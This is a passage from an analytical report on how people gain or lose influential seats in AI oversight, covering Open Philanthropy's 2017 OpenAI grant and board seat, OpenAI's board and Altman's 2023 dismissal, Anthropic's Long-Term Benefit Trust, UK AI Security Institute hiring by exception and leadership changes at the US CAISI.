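Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations that were trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to reshape society), were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It reasoned that such organisations would largely determine whether people could do good safety research and whether the rest of the field took that research seriously. A funder working closely with one of them could push for both, and would also learn a lot about AI and get to know leading researchers.

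The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others in this area. Open Philanthropy explained that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It also distrusted plans made more than ten years ahead, so it thought a close relationship with an important organisation was more promising than any single line of research. OpenAI had enough other income that it would not depend on the grant.

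Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. One of its main questions would be whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

### The ties behind the grant

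Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisory role matters at least as much as the shared house. Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI. Those two may have stayed out of the discussion, and many others may have taken part. If the two did take part, they were well informed but likely to judge OpenAI generously.

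Open Philanthropy also did not name the person who investigated the grant. Either Karnofsky assessed a proposal to put himself on a board, or a colleague assessed a proposal to put their boss on one. Open Philanthropy considered the informal relationships an advantage because it expected them to help the two organisations communicate.

The tie certainly existed, because the funder published it, and it could easily have affected the decision. It is much harder to show that it made the decision worse. Open Philanthropy predicted that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came soon, and OpenAI has since become one of the two or three leading companies in the field. Advisers who worked at OpenAI may have been well placed to foresee this.

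### Arguments about the money and the seat

Critics of the grant have mostly worried about the money. They argue that the $30 million let OpenAI do more research sooner, which sped up AI progress generally, and that Open Philanthropy could show no benefit in return. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway. Its original backers had promised up to $1 billion, so without the grant it would probably have asked them for more or done its 2019 fundraising earlier.

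How good this reply is depends on how much other money OpenAI could really get. One way to picture the problem is to treat research as a series of draws from an urn. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n experiments is:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

An organisation with only the grant to spend could run 30 experiments and would have a 26% chance of a breakthrough. The grant would raise the chance from 63% to 73% for an organisation that could already afford 100 experiments, and from 99.3% to 99.5% for one that could already afford 500. Defenders object to this whole calculation because an AI lab doesn't need a breakthrough to raise its next round, and can often do so with a few smaller results and an enthusiastic investor.

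The value of the seat is harder to judge. Defenders say that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance and that some good came of it, but that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. That may well be true, since boards meet in private and a director who talks colleagues out of a bad idea leaves little trace. But without those details, outsiders can't apply Open Philanthropy's own test of whether the partnership changed anything.

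Young companies routinely give board seats to their main investors, though some critics object to buying a seat at all. Defenders recall that Altman treated this seat as a friendly invitation, not as a condition of a deal. Unlike an investor, a grant-maker has no shares to protect. The seat was unusual because it came with the specific job of overseeing safety. Karnofsky had thought about AI risk for years, but he got that job because he ran the organisation that was paying.

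### Why the funder stopped publishing its ties

Five months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most disclosures of this kind. It also removed most of the old ones from its website, leaving a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy also defended making grants to people its staff knew, arguing that its investigators have strong connections in their fields and that a ban would have made it miss some of its best opportunities.

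Staff still had to disclose relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. Open Philanthropy has published a summary of its later conflict of interest policy, which is fairly strict. Each investigator lists any relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees who might be relevant to their grants, and updates the list at least once a year. The legal team identifies serious conflicts and can require the investigator to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. The policy also covers referrals, and gives the example of a staff member referring a relative for a job.

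Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI would clearly have belonged on such a list. But the legal team draws up its list of serious conflicts in consultation with the organisation's leadership, and in 2017 Karnofsky led the organisation. Internal rules like these are a good check on a junior investigator but a much weaker one on the person at the top, for whom publication would be more effective.

Private disclosure can prevent a biased decision, but outsiders reading about a 2018 grant can't tell whether a personal tie was involved. The privacy argument still has some merit, because the 2017 page made public the living arrangements of two researchers who weren't deciding on the grant. Open Philanthropy could have described such ties without names, for example by saying that its director shared a house with two of the grantee's employees.

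### How later directors joined OpenAI's board

Three later directors, Natasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis and Helen Toner, testified in 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The Oakland jury had to consider whether Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had breached their duties to the charity, so the lawyers had little reason to ask how each director got a seat.

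Zilis's route to OpenAI's board is the best documented. According to Local News Matters, Brockman offered her the job of chief operating officer in OpenAI's early days, but she chose to advise it unpaid for ten hours a week instead. She met Musk there and later worked for three of his companies. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Zilis testified that she asked him whether she should stay close to the other founders to keep information flowing, and that he wanted her to. Altman later invited her to join the board, and she served from 2020 to 2023.

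Altman was Zilis's sponsor, and the board she joined was supposed to oversee him. A chief executive who invites directors can invite people he expects to agree with him. Zilis considered Altman a friend, but she testified that several incidents made her worry about his candour. In one, OpenAI considered a large energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both disclosed the interest and did not vote, but she still found the proposal very odd.

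OpenAI handled Zilis's conflict less formally. In July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it, she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her children. The board considered whether she should remain a director and decided she could. She testified that she didn't discuss her work on the board with Musk. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Brockman said he learned of the relationship from media reports and trusted her to manage any conflict. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the relationship put her in a position to pass information to Musk, "which she did".

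Zilis left the board after Musk started a rival company, xAI. She had earlier voted for the 2023 contract with Microsoft that Musk later challenged in his lawsuit, which is some evidence that she wasn't simply acting for him. Still, the board relied on her to manage her own conflict of interest, whereas it had the two men with an interest in Helion recuse themselves from that vote.

Much less is known about how the other two directors joined the board. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner, the director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined in late 2021. Press reports of their testimony do not show who proposed them or whether the board considered anyone else.

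| Director | Time on the board | How they got the seat | Tie disclosed or given in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | From 2017 | With Open Philanthropy's grant | Shared a house with two OpenAI researchers; engaged to the sister of one |
| McCauley | November 2018 to November 2023 | Not reported | None reported |
| Zilis | 2020 to 2023 | Altman invited her | Worked for Musk, the father of her children |
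| Toner | Late 2021 to November 2023 | Not reported | None reported |

One theory is that McCauley and Toner joined OpenAI's board through the same circle as Karnofsky. In December 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* linked some of the directors who had removed Altman to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. But belonging to the same movement doesn't establish that anyone in it nominated these directors, and a board looking for people who took AI risk seriously would have found many candidates there anyway.

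However McCauley and Toner got their seats, both backed the board's decision to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Toner cited his lack of "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Employees threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal. McCauley and Toner then left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

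OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and its decision to do so suggests that directors who join by invitation can still act independently. But the board couldn't run the company without the staff, and most of the pressure to bring him back came from people who had no vote, so choosing the right directors may not be enough to ensure effective oversight.

### Anthropic's trust

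Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in late 2020, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now its president. In 2023 the founders gave some of the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees own no part of Anthropic and take no share of its profits, though the company pays them for their time.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow gradually. In December 2023 it could elect one of five. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the trust's directors make up a majority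 of the authorised board.

The trust also receives advance notice of some major decisions, and the trustees advise the board and management. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion about the 2026 filing. Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, so the trust's power depends on whether its directors have the votes.

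In early October 2026, directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were one short of a majority on the company's board. The board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, which had filled three of them with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth in May, and the trust hadn't replaced him.

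If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a new model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei could have released it, because the chief executive can normally break a 3–3 tie. With a fourth trust director, the vote would have been 4–3 for delay. Amodei couldn't have broken a tie where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal. But on ordinary safety decisions, the trust had gone about five months without the majority it was entitled to, only because it hadn't appointed a fourth director.

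### Who chooses the trustees

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search and interview process. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. More recently, Anthropic (2026) has described the existing trustees as selecting new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", without explaining whether the company can block a candidate.

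This is another chain of trust, like the one MATS uses to choose its mentors. The company chose the first trustees, and they chose the next ones. The trustees choose most of the directors, who oversee the company. The company's influence weakens with each step after the first, but the chain still starts with the people it is meant to check. Nobody seems to have issued an open call at any stage. The one-year terms could be a chance to drop a trustee who isn't working out, but they can evidently be renewed, since Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson stayed from 2023 until January 2026.

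One of the first five was Paul Christiano, who had been Karnofsky's housemate and Dario Amodei's colleague in 2017. He had since founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The earlier ties are documented, but they are weak evidence that he got the seat through acquaintance, because he was one of the best-known researchers in the field and a search that ignored friendships could easily have found him.

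Of the original group, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. By the summer of 2026 the trust had four members, according to Anthropic, and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported a further appointment that October. If nobody has left since, the trustees are:

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 |
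| Richard Fontaine | National security | After 2023 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Summer 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 |

The newer members have long public careers and seem much less likely than the original five to owe their standing to the AI safety community. TheWrap counted at least two of the original five as connected to effective altruism. The newer members have less to lose if they fall out with Anthropic's founders, which is an advantage in an overseer.

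The trade-off is less expertise in AI safety, which Anthropic's filing lists first among the fields its trustees are meant to cover. None of the five made their name in technical safety research. Cuéllar comes closest, having co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though trustees can ask experts for advice, and a generalist may find an adviser more easily than a specialist can become independent.

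The directors the trust has chosen have a similar profile. Shah said Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, was chosen for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and, as Anthropic pointed out, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Liddell was a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House and a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026).

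Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. Running drug trials is useful preparation for deciding whether a product is safe enough to release. But neither man has a background in AI research, so they will depend heavily on the company's staff for answers to technical questions. The trust announces its appointees with warm praise but doesn't publish who suggested them or which candidates it rejected.

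### What the founders can still do

According to the same filing, Anthropic's seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board, and people who buy shares on the stock market have almost no say.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. That exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She therefore has a formal part in choosing some of the directors who will oversee her and her brother.

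The founders may also be able to change the trust itself. Anthropic set it up with what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment, and that a company rarely gets something like this right the first time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out the risk that stockholders could overrule the trustees in the kind of dispute the trust exists for.

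The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so that risk now comes less from outside investors than from the founders themselves. On thezvi's reading of the filing, founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of shares, which vote only on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The power to overrule the trust might be a reasonable safeguard if the trust strays from its purpose. But if the trustees ever fired the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, staff who opposed the firing would have a legal way to reverse it as well as the threat to resign.

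As of early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust seems to be a party, was public. loops wrote that the voting agreement might commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way, and urged Anthropic to publish both agreements. The trust agreement presumably contains the rules for choosing and replacing trustees, including any role the company has in the process. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic.

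## The UK AI Security Institute and exceptions from open competition

Anthropic's trustees can fill a seat by private search without asking anyone's permission. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which must normally hire through fair and open competition. But the institute has lawfully hired some of its most important specialists through exceptions to that rule, with the regulator's agreement.

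### What the law allows

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from fair and open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when the civil service needs the exemption to join a government employment initiative that also involves major employers. The second ground covers schemes for people such as veterans and care leavers. The first ground is very broad, and section 12 doesn't define those needs. The section also lets the Commission make rules about how departments choose people under an exception, so an exempt appointment can still come with conditions.

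The Commission has turned these grounds into ten numbered exceptions, three of which could easily apply to an AI specialist. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments of up to two years, where the need is so urgent or the job so short that a full competition would be impracticable or disproportionate. Exception 3 covers secondments of up to two years, in which someone from an outside organisation works in the civil service. Exception 4 covers people with highly specialist skills that are hard to find in the civil service, if an open competition is unlikely to produce suitable candidates in time.

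Exception 4, for highly specialist skills, seems well suited to AI researchers, but departments rarely use it. Of the 461 requests the Civil Service Commission considered in 2024 to 2025, 227 were for secondments, 180 for temporary appointments and only 5 for highly specialist skills. Exception 1, for temporary appointments, is easier to justify because a department has to show that the need is urgent or short-term, but not that the person's skills are rare.

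### Who has to approve an exception

Departments decide most exceptions themselves, and the Commission audits a sample afterwards. Departments need the Commission's approval in advance for posts at director level (Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2) and above, and for anyone at a lower grade who is paid at least the minimum salary for director level. They also need approval to keep an appointee for more than two years, or to appoint the same person by exception twice within 12 months. The salary minimum was £88,000 in 2018 and had risen to £97,000 by the time Owen, then the Commission's interim chief executive, explained the rules in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.

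The salary test covers many of the institute's staff. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists five pay levels between £65,000 and £145,000, each combining a base salary and a technical allowance. The threshold is £97,000, so anyone hired by exception at the top three levels would need the Commission's approval, even if they managed nobody. Hannah, coming straight from her fellowship, would probably join at one of the bottom two levels, where the department could approve the exception itself.

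| Kind of exception | Who approves it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Below the salary threshold, for up to two years | The department | Yearly totals |
| At or above the threshold, one case at a time | The Commission, for a particular person | Name, post, type of exception and length, every month |
| At or above the threshold, under a class approval | The Commission, for a type of post; the department then chooses the people | The same details, every six months |

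The Commission seldom rejects requests for exceptions. In 2024 to 2025 it considered 126 requests for new appointments at or above the threshold. It approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and rejected none. Of 233 requests to keep more junior people beyond their approved term or for more than two years, it rejected 4. The Commission may be lenient, or departments may drop their weaker cases before submitting them. It encourages departments to ask for advice early, so both explanations are probably partly true.

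### The agreement with the institute

According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission in 2024 about the difficulty of hiring people whom AI companies were also pursuing and who normally expected to start work within a week of applying. In its business case, the department argued that the institute had to be set up quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

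The Commission responded by piloting what it called class approvals. Normally a department finds a candidate, writes a case and waits for an answer. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees in advance to a number of appointments of a certain kind, and the department then finds the people. At first the institute could recruit only a small number this way. The Commission limited the types of role and the method of recruitment, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on whom it had appointed. Once satisfied with the reporting, the Commission raised the department's allowance, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it doesn't name.

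The Commission had already allowed departments to recruit temporary staff in bulk for Brexit, for up to three years and on salaries of up to £142,500, without consulting it on each appointment. The FDA, the senior civil servants' union, objected at the time in *Suspending open and fair competition for Brexit is a worrying development*, though it accepted that departments needed more capacity. The institute's arrangement seems to have added conditions on how it assesses candidates.

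The Commission presents the arrangement as a success, and its chief executive wrote that it had not lowered standards. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, credited it with bringing in world-class specialists. Both helped make it work, so neither is a neutral judge. The account is good evidence of what the two bodies agreed, but weak evidence of how well the arrangement worked, because it doesn't give the size of the allowance, the number of applicants or the time saved.

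### Fifteen appointments

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, which covers April to September 2025, lists who got these jobs. Fifteen of its 33 entries are for the institute, still listed under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. All 15 are temporary appointments under Exception 1, at Pay Band 2, for 24 months. The other 18 are secondments, mostly of lawyers to the competition regulator.

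The institute's 15 posts include Head of Alignment, which the department reported on 9 April, and Chief Information Security Officer, one of six posts it reported together on 24 October, after the period had ended. The list also includes a head of testing, several research and software engineers, and a data scientist. At least the heads of testing and alignment are safety-critical roles. "Pay Band 2" can refer to either the grade or the salary, so the engineers are probably listed because of their salaries.

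Fifteen is a minimum. The list leaves out people whose names the Commission has withheld for confidentiality. It also leaves out staff below the salary threshold, who appear only in answers to freedom of information requests. In August 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to one such request explained that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff at the institute. A second *Response* (2024) listed appointments between 4 July and 19 August that year. Five were technical staff at the institute, one at Grade 7 and four at the grade below, and the department withheld their names as personal data. (It gave the total for all its teams as 14 people, but its table has 15.)

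Anyone who checked only the better-known monthly list, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2*, would miss the institute. The October 2025 list has eight entries for the department, all secondments and none at the institute, although the department reported six of the institute's appointments that month.

### Public adverts for exempt jobs

The institute can use an exception to appoint someone without advertising the job, but it has advertised some of these jobs anyway. In summer 2024 the AI Safety Institute's *UX Engineer* advert offered £85,000 to £115,000 for 12 to 24 months' work. It gave the closing date and the skills required, and listed "Temporary (not fair and open)" as one of the contract types. At least two other adverts from the same period had the same label, one for four posts and the other for a single job paying up to £135,000.

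The label probably meant that the institute was not promising to follow the full rules for an open competition, though to applicants it must have looked like an admission that someone had already fixed the result. Adverts from that year also described real tests. The AI Safety Institute (2024) advert for senior software engineers listed a coding test, a take-home test and four interviews, though it gave the contract type only as "Fixed term". It also warned that the process might vary between candidates, which the rules for open competitions seldom allow.

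An exception permits selection through contacts, but it doesn't show that this happened. Hannah might get a job at the institute because her supervisor phoned a team leader, who interviewed only her, or because she saw an advert and beat 200 strangers in a coding test. If the institute used Exception 1, her entry on the Commission's list would be the same either way. Secondments are even harder to interpret, because the Commission counts them as exceptions even when the person won an open competition.

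The Civil Service Commission doesn't publish how the institute found each person. Its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) recommended that departments be able to show how they had identified the person, and said that the process should be "as open, fair and merit-based as possible" even under an exception. With a class approval, the Commission can't ask in advance, because it gives its approval before the department has anyone in mind. Adding two columns to the list, for whether the institute advertised the job and how many people applied, would settle most of the question without revealing anything private about the person appointed.

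Until then, these records can't settle whether any of the 15 had a sponsor.

### How the institute recruits now

By 2026 the institute was using a fairly standard hiring process. According to its advert for a programme manager, applicants submit a CV and a cover note of up to 500 words. Those who pass that stage have a short screening interview and then do a take-home work test. They then have a technical interview, in which someone already doing the job discusses the test with them, a behavioural interview about priorities and working with others, and half an hour with senior leaders. The advert doesn't mention references or state whether the appointment is by exception.

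The institute also reviews applications as they arrive and encourages people to apply early. That gives a small advantage to anyone with a friend there who tells them a job is about to be advertised, but even with the friend's support, they would have to pass the work test before the longer interviews.

The department made a firmer commitment to open competition for the two most senior posts. In June 2026 it advertised publicly for a director and a chief research officer, who were to lead about 200 staff as equals. Both adverts, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer*, commit the department to selection on merit through fair and open competition. The director's salary was £100,000 to £162,500, and the chief research officer's was £230,000 to £240,000.

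Candidates for either post sent a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates would take part in what the department called a fireside chat, complete a take-home task and meet staff. These stages were not pass or fail, but they gave the panel points to explore in the final interview. A Commissioner normally chairs external competitions at director level, which adds an outsider to the panel.

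The department also tried to give candidates without contacts there the inside knowledge that others might get from friends. Oliver Ilott, the senior official responsible for AI, held an open online session about each job, and anyone on the shortlist could ask for an informal talk that would not count towards the assessment.

According to the chief research officer's advert, candidates who didn't meet the nationality rules might still be appointable by "an alternative appointment route", subject to approval. That route could be a secondment, which an earlier advert for engineers had suggested for candidates in the same position. If so, the department could run a full public competition and the winner would still appear in the Commission's figures as an exception.

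### Speed, pay and scarce skills

Speed is the strongest argument for the exception. Suppose the institute has one vacancy for a research engineer and would hire anyone who scores at least 75 on its test. In the first week, a candidate scores 80. In an open competition, the panel has to assess everyone who applies before the deadline, and if someone scores 90 in the fourth week, it must offer that person the job. By then the first candidate may have joined a company and the second may have other offers. Under an exception, the institute can hire the first candidate straight away.

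The same freedom favours people with contacts, because they tend to hear about jobs first. If the institute takes the first good applicant each time, it can end up hiring members of one network even though everyone passed an honest test and nobody recommended anyone. It also gets a weaker hire, say one who scores 80 rather than 90, whenever the better candidate would have accepted.

It is less clear how quickly the institute needs to hire. A week from application to first day sounds optimistic even for private companies, and OpenAI took more than a month to fill its head of preparedness post. The institute's own process now has five stages after the application, followed by security checks. The Civil Service Commission's ordinary rules also offer a partial alternative to exceptions, because they allow rolling recruitment as long as nobody gets a job ahead of someone who did better. If the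 institute had plenty of vacancies, it could hire everyone above a fixed score, in any order, under those rules.

Pay is a weaker argument for exceptions. The government struggles to match AI companies' salaries, but technical allowances close that gap, and the department offered the chief research officer £230,000 through an open competition. High pay also makes exceptions harder to use because it needs approval.

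The argument from scarce skills is more convincing for some posts than for others. Few people in Britain could lead research on alignment, and an open competition might attract hundreds of applicants but none of those few. But the institute's 15 appointments also include software engineers, a programme manager and an information security chief, jobs that many large organisations advertise. These posts may have required unusual knowledge of AI, or appointing people without open competition may simply have been the easiest way to build a team quickly.

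### Objections to the exception

Without a comparison of applicants, nobody can check that the institute chose the best one. The Commission's conditions guard against hiring an incompetent friend, because each person must meet a standard, but they don't ensure that a better candidate with no connection to the institute had a chance. The employer in the worked example with 75 places had the same problem.

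The public also has reason to be wary of exceptions in general. According to Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024), the Commission began two reviews that August after concerns that departments had appointed officials with Labour Party links soon after the general election. Nothing in the records connects the institute to that dispute. The review of departments' own decisions found 550 exceptions in July and August, about half the usual number, and only two minor breaches, both over record-keeping, and the Commission was largely satisfied.

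The Civil Service Commission criticised some departments for approving the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner, or for giving little detail on why they had chosen a particular person. All 15 of the AI Security Institute's listed appointments are for the full two years. The institute may have good reasons, since few researchers would leave a company for six months in government, but the list doesn't include them. According to the Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), a check a year later found that 52% of the 70 organisations it regulates had fully adopted its recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them.

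Conflicts of interest need particular care at a body that tests companies' models. The institute said in its 2024 adverts that its staff included senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An engineer's knowledge of how those companies work is valuable, but the engineer may also have friends there or own shares. The department is responsible for checking for such conflicts, and the Commission recommends that every request for an exception cover them thoroughly.

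The two-year limit is the main protection against a temporary exception turning into a permanent job. A department can make people appointed under Exception 1 permanent without an open competition only in junior administrative grades. The first of the institute's 15 appointments was reported in April 2025, so these terms will start to run out in about spring 2027. The institute can then ask the Commission for an extension, let the person go, or advertise the job. If it advertises, the person in the post will be a strong candidate on merit, partly because of two years' experience gained through an appointment that didn't require open competition.

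## Choosing and removing safety officials in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the smaller American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute, lost two directors within about three months in 2026. It tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, so the people who lead that work hold safety-critical roles. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

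The Commerce Department chooses these leaders. In 2024 some NIST staff reportedly tried and failed to stop one of its appointments. In 2026 the White House reportedly objected to a new director, who was out of the job within days.

### How a network can keep someone out

A sponsor can use standing to get someone a post or to keep someone out of one. If an official tells a department that a candidate is unacceptable and the department drops her, he has in effect used a **veto**, whether or not any rule gave him one. When the Senate rejects a president's nominee, there is a vote and a public record, whereas an informal veto may be a single phone call.

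It is usually easier to block someone than to sponsor them. One enthusiastic official can put Hannah's name forward, but she gets the job only if nobody with enough influence objects. Suppose five officials could each stop an appointment, and each independently objects to one candidate in ten. The chance that a candidate gets past all of them is:

P(nobody objects) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If five officials must each approve a candidate, and each independently approves 90% of candidates, about two in five candidates fail. If the officials share the same suspicions, they will tend to object to the same people. More candidates then get through overall, up to 90%, but people with a background the officials distrust almost never do.

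Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* listed five people who were influential in AI policy in June 2026: the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, an official at the National Economic Council and the national cyber director. The Treasury secretary doesn't oversee AI testing, but he was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's models. David Sacks, who had shaped much of the policy, had already left for the president's science council. Axios didn't report that any of these people could block an appointment at CAISI, but a department that wanted to avoid objections would have had trouble working out whom to ask.

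Vetoes are also harder to study than sponsorship because a candidate blocked early is never announced, while one who is successfully sponsored becomes a publicly known official. Most vetoes that become public happen late in the process, and outsiders don't know how many happen early.

### Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024

In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to an important post at the institute. The story cited at least two anonymous sources who it said had direct knowledge of the situation. One of them claimed that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary at the time, had reportedly chosen him herself.

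According to VentureBeat, staff feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The movement's donors fund much of the work on AI safety, including some policy fellows in Congress. Staff also had doubts about longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity deserves priority. Critics of effective altruism and longtermism, like some of Horizon's critics, worry that these ideas draw attention away from present harms.

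The evidence for a staff revolt is thin. VentureBeat didn't say how many people had threatened to resign, so its story would be true even if only two scientists had made the threat in anger. It also didn't say whether its sources worked at NIST. Some readers concluded that they didn't, because a reporter would normally include a detail that made the story stronger, but a source inside the agency might have asked the reporter to leave it out to avoid being identified. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied to requests for comment when the story came out.

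It's still plausible that some staff were unhappy. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had written to NIST, criticising its lack of transparency about the institute and its failure to announce a competition for research grants. They were concerned about a possible grant to RAND, which VentureBeat described as having ties to effective altruism. Staff who then heard that the secretary had personally picked someone from the same movement already had a reason to be suspicious.

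VentureBeat quoted one outside expert, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He sympathised with the scientists, whose agency was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best people. But he called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work that President Biden's 2023 executive order had given the institute, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He thought a quick hire deserved praise because the order's deadlines required one.

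In April, Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. His experience was close to ideal for this. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, where he launched a project to test companies' models from outside that became METR. But he wasn't a biologist or a weapons expert, so Kaushik's praise is more convincing about testing AI models than about the weapons themselves.

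Departments praise the people they appoint, but outsiders can check this record, and very few people had done more of this kind of work. The announcement is also some evidence that no single movement had taken over the institute. Of the four other leaders named that day, two came from universities and two from elsewhere in government, and none had a similar background in AI safety research.

Raimondo was Christiano's sponsor because she appointed him, but it isn't public who first suggested him to her. He had ties to the AI safety network, having advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A friend from that network might have recommended him, but an official with no connection to it could also have found him by looking for people who tested AI models professionally.

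### Collin Burns's few days in April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI, then within days chose Chris Fall instead. Burns, too, was a technical researcher from the companies whose models he would have tested, having worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic.

According to the Washington Post, officials asked Burns to resign. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, summarised the Post's explanation as being that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

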